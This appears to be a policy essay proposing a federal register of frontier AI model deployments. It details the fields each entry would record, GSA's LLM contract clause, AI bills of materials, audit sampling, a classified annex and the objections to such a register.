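The State Department moved StateChat from Claude to an OpenAI model, a change that a list of use cases would not record. AI inventories treat each tool as having one purpose, which works for a fraud score or a license plate reader. But thousands of employees can use a frontier model for whatever they are working on, and its maker can change the version without the agency buying anything. The model may also run as an agent, which takes a series of steps on its own and can open files or operate other systems.

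In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026), Natalie Buda Smith, the Library of Congress's director of digital strategy, calls AI "more like a utility than a capital investment". A register of frontier models could record which agencies have access to each model and how much they use it, much as an electricity company records connections and reads meters without asking customers to list every appliance.

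The register would count deployments, each defined as one agency's access to frontier models through one product or one cloud account. The benefits agency in the earlier example, with one chatbot, two models and three use cases, would register one deployment. If its staff also used a frontier model inside their records software, it would register two.

The register also needs a rule for which models count as frontier models. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of more than 10^26 computing operations in training, but an agency can't check that figure. It would be simpler for OMB to publish a list of model families each year and keep each family on it for as long as any agency runs it. Otherwise StateChat could drop off the register just because its model was old.

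### What each entry would have to record

The company that runs the model knows which version answers each request, but the agency may not, especially if a product sends different questions to different models. OMB doesn't ask for the model or the version on its form, although some agencies could easily supply both. An official from the National Nuclear Security Administration said at the conference Will covered that the agency uses only specific models, so it must know which ones.

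The vendor is the company that sells the product, and the host is the company whose computers run the model. OMB's form has a field for the vendor, and its field for the approved system sometimes reveals the host. Neither field identifies the model's maker if that is a third company. Usually only the sellers of other products can say whether those products contain the same model.

The vendor's sign-in records show how many people have accounts and how many have used them recently. Recent use is the better measure, but the inventory has no field for either number. The Energy Department's estimated license counts show that an agency can at least publish the number of accounts. To break the figures down by office, the agency would have to match the accounts to its staff directory.

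OMB asks what data trained or tested a model and whether the use case involves personal information. It doesn't ask what a running model can access, such as a shared drive, a case file system or the internet. The agency's security office should know, because it approves the system, but one approval can cover a whole platform and include little detail about a particular chatbot's connections.

For an agent, the most important field is a plain list of what it may do without a person's approval. An agent that drafts refusal letters is much less worrying than one that sends them. Rudolf Rojas, who leads IT security at the Agriculture Department, told the conference that keeping a person in the loop had become "untenable" because of staff and budget cuts. He wants agents to have "minimal privileges, minimal role" and would let them run alone only where an agency monitors its networks well. Whoever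 configures an agent has to set those privileges, so the information exists, but OMB's form has no field for it.

Usage logs may sit with the vendor, the host or the agency, so the register should record who holds them and when they expire. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause from March, would have required vendors to let agencies export their full chat histories, and to delete all government data when the contract ended unless the government told them otherwise. An agency that forgot to export first would have lost its best evidence of how staff had used the model. Similarly, on a small scale, some employees lost their chats when HHS switched off Claude.

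The last field is a history of changes and incidents. Vendors are the first to know about a new version, but agency staff may be the first to notice that it behaves badly. The March draft required vendors to report security incidents within 72 hours to the contracting officer and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, but neither compiles the AI inventory. The requirement might also not cover an AI agent that wrongly rejected 200 applications, because a security incident means something like a data breach.

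### A sample entry

The table fills in these fields for an invented agency, the Inland Harbors Administration. The companies and models are invented too.

| Field | Entry | Who supplies it | In the public copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | HarborChat, a chatbot for staff | Agency | Yes |
| Models and versions | Alder 4, version of September 14, 2026, for long questions; Alder 4 Small for the rest | Host | Names, but not versions |
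| Maker, vendor, host | Alder Labs, Tern Software, Mica Cloud | Vendor | Yes |
| Other products with the same model | Search tool in the permit system | Sellers of those products | Yes |
| Offices and users | All nine offices; 6,200 accounts, of which 2,900 were active in November | Vendor and agency | Yes |
| Data and systems it can reach | Staff manual, permit files, email; not payroll | Security office | In general terms |
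| Actions without approval | Searches files and sorts permit applications into fast and slow queues; staff approve every email | Agency | Yes |
| Logs | Prompts, answers and agent steps; the vendor keeps them for 12 months | Vendor | Yes |
| Changes | New version of Alder 4 on September 22; the agency finished its tests on October 3 | Host and agency | Dates only |
| Incidents | November 4: showed an applicant's medical letter to an employee without access; the vendor reported it the next day | Vendor and agency | In summary |
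| Linked inventory entries | None | Chief AI officer | Yes |
| Last confirmed | December 1, 2026 | Chief AI officer | Yes |

The agency's AI inventory could have no individual entries, because HarborChat mostly drafts, summarizes and searches, and those uses can go on the collective list. Unlike that list, the register entry shows that staff used the new version for 11 days before the agency had finished testing it, and that HarborChat sorts permit applications without approval. The sorting is a decision about the public and should have its own inventory entry. A requester would also know from the register that any request for the September logs has to arrive within a year.

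### GSA's contract clause

GSA's clause 552.239-7001, which covers large language models (LLMs), comes closest to requiring vendors to supply these facts. GSA wrote it mainly to protect government data and adopted it in the autumn of 2026 after two drafts.

| | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Any AI that a contractor provides or uses under a GSA Schedule contract | LLMs that process government data under any GSA contract, except those inside common commercial products | LLM products the government buys, including document and productivity tools |
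| Companies further down the chain | Everyone who provides, operates or licenses the AI | Four types of company, each with its own terms | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Naming the models | All AI systems, within 30 days of the award | 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model | Absent from FedScoop's account |
| Notice of a change that makes the model worse | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |

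The June terms come from Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), and the final terms come from Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). Will's article is a summary, so anyone relying on a duty to name models should check the clause itself.

The final clause took effect on October 19 as a class deviation, a policy GSA can use before it finishes a formal regulation. New contracts include the clause, and contracting officers decide whether to add it to existing ones. GSA also planned to add it to its Schedule contracts on November 6, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. DHS's $1 billion Palantir agreement rests on a Schedule contract, so the clause could eventually apply to it. GSA's rules don't cover contracts that the Defense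 Department writes itself.

The final version catches embedded models better than the June draft because it covers AI in document and productivity tools. Its weakness for a register is the rule about subcontractors. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely agreed. That makes sense for protecting data, but a register has to record who made each model. If a cloud company runs the model on its own servers and the model's maker never sees the data, the maker may have no duties at all.

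The seven-day notice won't keep a version history up to date either. It applies only if a change increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes the model less accurate, so a vendor that switches to a better model need not report it under this rule. The March draft would have helped more, because it would have required vendors to make reasonable efforts to give agencies a new major version 30 days before withdrawing the old one, and a minor version 15 days before. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) states that the final clause still pairs notice of model changes with access to the successor and tests that the buyer can run.

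### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials is a list of the components inside a program. Security teams use it to check quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. An AI version adds the models. CyberMaterial lists its elements as models, datasets, software components, providers, licenses and dependencies. An agency that held such a list for every product it used could have searched for "Claude" on the day of Trump's order.

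G7 (2026) guidance of May 12 sets out the minimum that these lists should contain beyond the contents of an ordinary software list. Experts from the group's cybersecurity agencies worked on it from August 2025 to February 2026. It is voluntary, but Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act has parallel duties that will be binding once they take effect. In July, CISA and its partners in other countries updated the standard for ordinary software lists in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) states that the new standard covers AI software and online services, and that organizations should request these lists when buying software.

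An agency can ask for a component list now, but a vendor can decline unless the contract requires one. The list describes a product, so it can't show how many people use the model or what the agency has connected to it. For an online service, the list can also go out of date overnight, and the simplest fix would be a contract term requiring the vendor to send a new one whenever it changes the model.

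### Reports from model companies and cloud hosts

Model companies and cloud hosts could also report each federal customer's models, active accounts and volume of use directly to the government. No draft of GSA's clause required this. The March draft came closest by requiring a list of all AI systems for each contract, but each list would have gone to that contract's contracting officer, and nobody would have had to combine them.

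Provider reports would work well for direct licenses but badly for embedded models, because each company in a chain tends to know only its own customer. With the VA's cybersecurity product, for example, Anthropic knows that Amazon sells Claude, and Amazon knows that Andesite is a customer, but only Andesite can be sure that the VA is using Claude through its product. The company that sells the finished product should therefore be required to name the model. Reports from hosts could then serve as a check on the direct accounts.

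GSA's final clause may restrict the reporting of usage figures. It defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or support inferences about its nonpublic activities. A cloud company's count of how often each office uses a model might qualify. A vendor would be wise to get clear permission before reporting such figures, even to OMB, and should certainly not publish them. A register would need a rule specifying which figures providers send and to whom.

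### Finding and checking deployments without the vendor's help

Agencies can automate the log checks that auditors do by hand. An agency could search its cloud bills, sign-in records and web traffic every night and compare the results with the register.

Automatic searches miss models embedded in vendors' products, because the agency's network connects only to the vendor, whose servers then contact the model. They also miss chatbots on personal phones. Component lists help identify the embedded models, but there is little alternative to asking staff about the chatbots. In the face recognition audit, one agency's poll of its staff turned up more than 1,000 unreported searches.

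Auditors can check a register by sampling it. If they pick 60 entries at random and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all entries are wrong. To find missing deployments, they have to sample offices instead of entries. If an agency has 400 offices and auditors visit 50 at random and find unlisted frontier models in five, the best estimate is that 40 offices have them, with a plausible range of roughly 17 to 85. Unlike comparing two lists, this method can catch deployments that left no paperwork, provided that the auditors look at what staff have on their screens.

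### A classified annex

A register with the same exclusions as the civilian inventory would have missed Claude's use in Maven and at the NSA. The usual solution for secret programs is an annex that goes only to people with clearance, in this case the congressional defense and intelligence committees.

The annex would have the same fields as the public register. Some of its contents already exist, such as the classified list of Defense Department AI that GAO used in its review of AI purchases. In October 2024 the Biden administration told national security agencies to inventory their high-impact AI every year and report it to the White House. That instruction, which a president can withdraw, did not give Congress those inventories.

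Two additions would make the annex more useful than a closed briefing. Agencies should tell committees within a fixed time when they change the model in a system that helps select targets, because the public record doesn't show when Claude left Maven. They should also publish the number of entries in the annex. OMB already requires this kind of count when an agency waives safeguards for a use case it keeps secret. A single total for the whole department would reveal very little to an adversary, and a sudden change would give committee members a reason to ask questions.

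Secrecy makes the annex harder to verify. The agencies' own inspectors general would be the natural choice to sample it, because the president can block GAO from suing to obtain some intelligence records.

### Who could create the register

Published reform proposals have mostly tried to protect the inventories from cuts. In March 2025, before OMB replaced its AI memo, the Federation of American Scientists urged OMB to keep the inventories as detailed as they were. Langevin (2025), in *The Federation of American Scientists Calls on OMB*, argued that detailed inventories build public trust, help the government track successes and risks, and show AI vendors what agencies need. The last argument is useful because it gives vendors a reason to support disclosure.

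OMB could make the easiest improvement on its own by adding a field for the model's name to its yearly inventory instructions. Someone at the VA has already entered that information in another field without being asked. The larger changes, such as duties on companies and a classified annex that a president can't cancel, would need a law. Congress could pass one when it considers renewing the inventory requirement, which will otherwise lapse around February 2028.

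### Objections

#### Itemizing common tools is impracticable

OMB allows collective reporting because it thinks that a separate entry for every use of off-the-shelf AI would be impracticable. It is right that agencies couldn't list every instance of use, such as each report that a chatbot summarizes, but a register of deployments would be much shorter. An agency that gives 10,000 employees access to three chatbots would file three entries.

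The objection is stronger for models embedded in other software, because a large department may license hundreds of programs, many of which now have some AI feature. Investigating each one would take staff a great deal of time and produce many wrong answers. The register could borrow the test in GSA's final clause and cover a product only if the language model is a material feature and handles government data. Even then, the entries would be reliable only if vendors had to name the model.

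#### The list would help attackers

An attacker who knows which model version an agency runs can practice attacks on the same version. A list of what an agent can access and do would be even more useful to the attacker. This is the best reason not to publish every field in the register.

Security risk is not a good reason to have no register. The public copy of the sample entry leaves out the version and describes the connected systems only in general terms, and OMB already lets agencies remove sensitive details as long as they publish the rest. Agencies and vendors also announce many of these facts themselves. The complete file is a harder problem, because hundreds of entries together would show an adversary which single model the government depends on most. It needs to be protected as a sensitive database, with a short list of readers.

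#### The names of models are trade secrets

Some companies don't want competitors to know whose model their product uses. The June draft of GSA's clause included a trade secrets exception to its documentation requirements, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). If such an exception covered the model's name, it would defeat the register's purpose.

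The register's rules could require vendors to name the model to the agency in every case and let them argue for leaving the name out of the public copy. That argument should succeed only if the vendor actually keeps the name secret, which is also the test for Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may never learn that a federal contractor is using their model. The contractors' trade group PSC (2026) told GSA that passing the clause's duties on to these developers was unworkable, and it was probably right. A register doesn't need anything from the developers, because the company that runs the model knows which one it downloaded.

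#### More paperwork would slow useful adoption

Officials at 10 of the 12 agencies in GAO's 2025 report on generative AI said that existing federal policies, such as those on data privacy, could make the technology harder to adopt. Four agencies also said that it was changing too fast for their policies. Another reporting form would not help, and the agencies with the fewest staff would find it hardest to fill in.

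The time needed to maintain an entry has to be weighed against the time the tool saves. A State Department official estimates that StateChat saves its users about two hours a week. If 5,000 people used it, they would save 10,000 hours a week, and an entry that took 100 hours a year to maintain would use 1% of one week's savings. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, the entry would use 10% of one week's savings. Maintenance would take a larger share of the time saved by a chatbot with 20 users, so small deployments could have a shorter form, unless the model can act without approval.

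The register's accuracy depends largely on whether vendors and billing systems fill in most of the fields. If employees have to retype version numbers every few weeks, the register will soon be wrong, just as the date fields in the inventory often are. OMB could also drop the collective certification for any tool on the register, so that agencies would replace one form with another.
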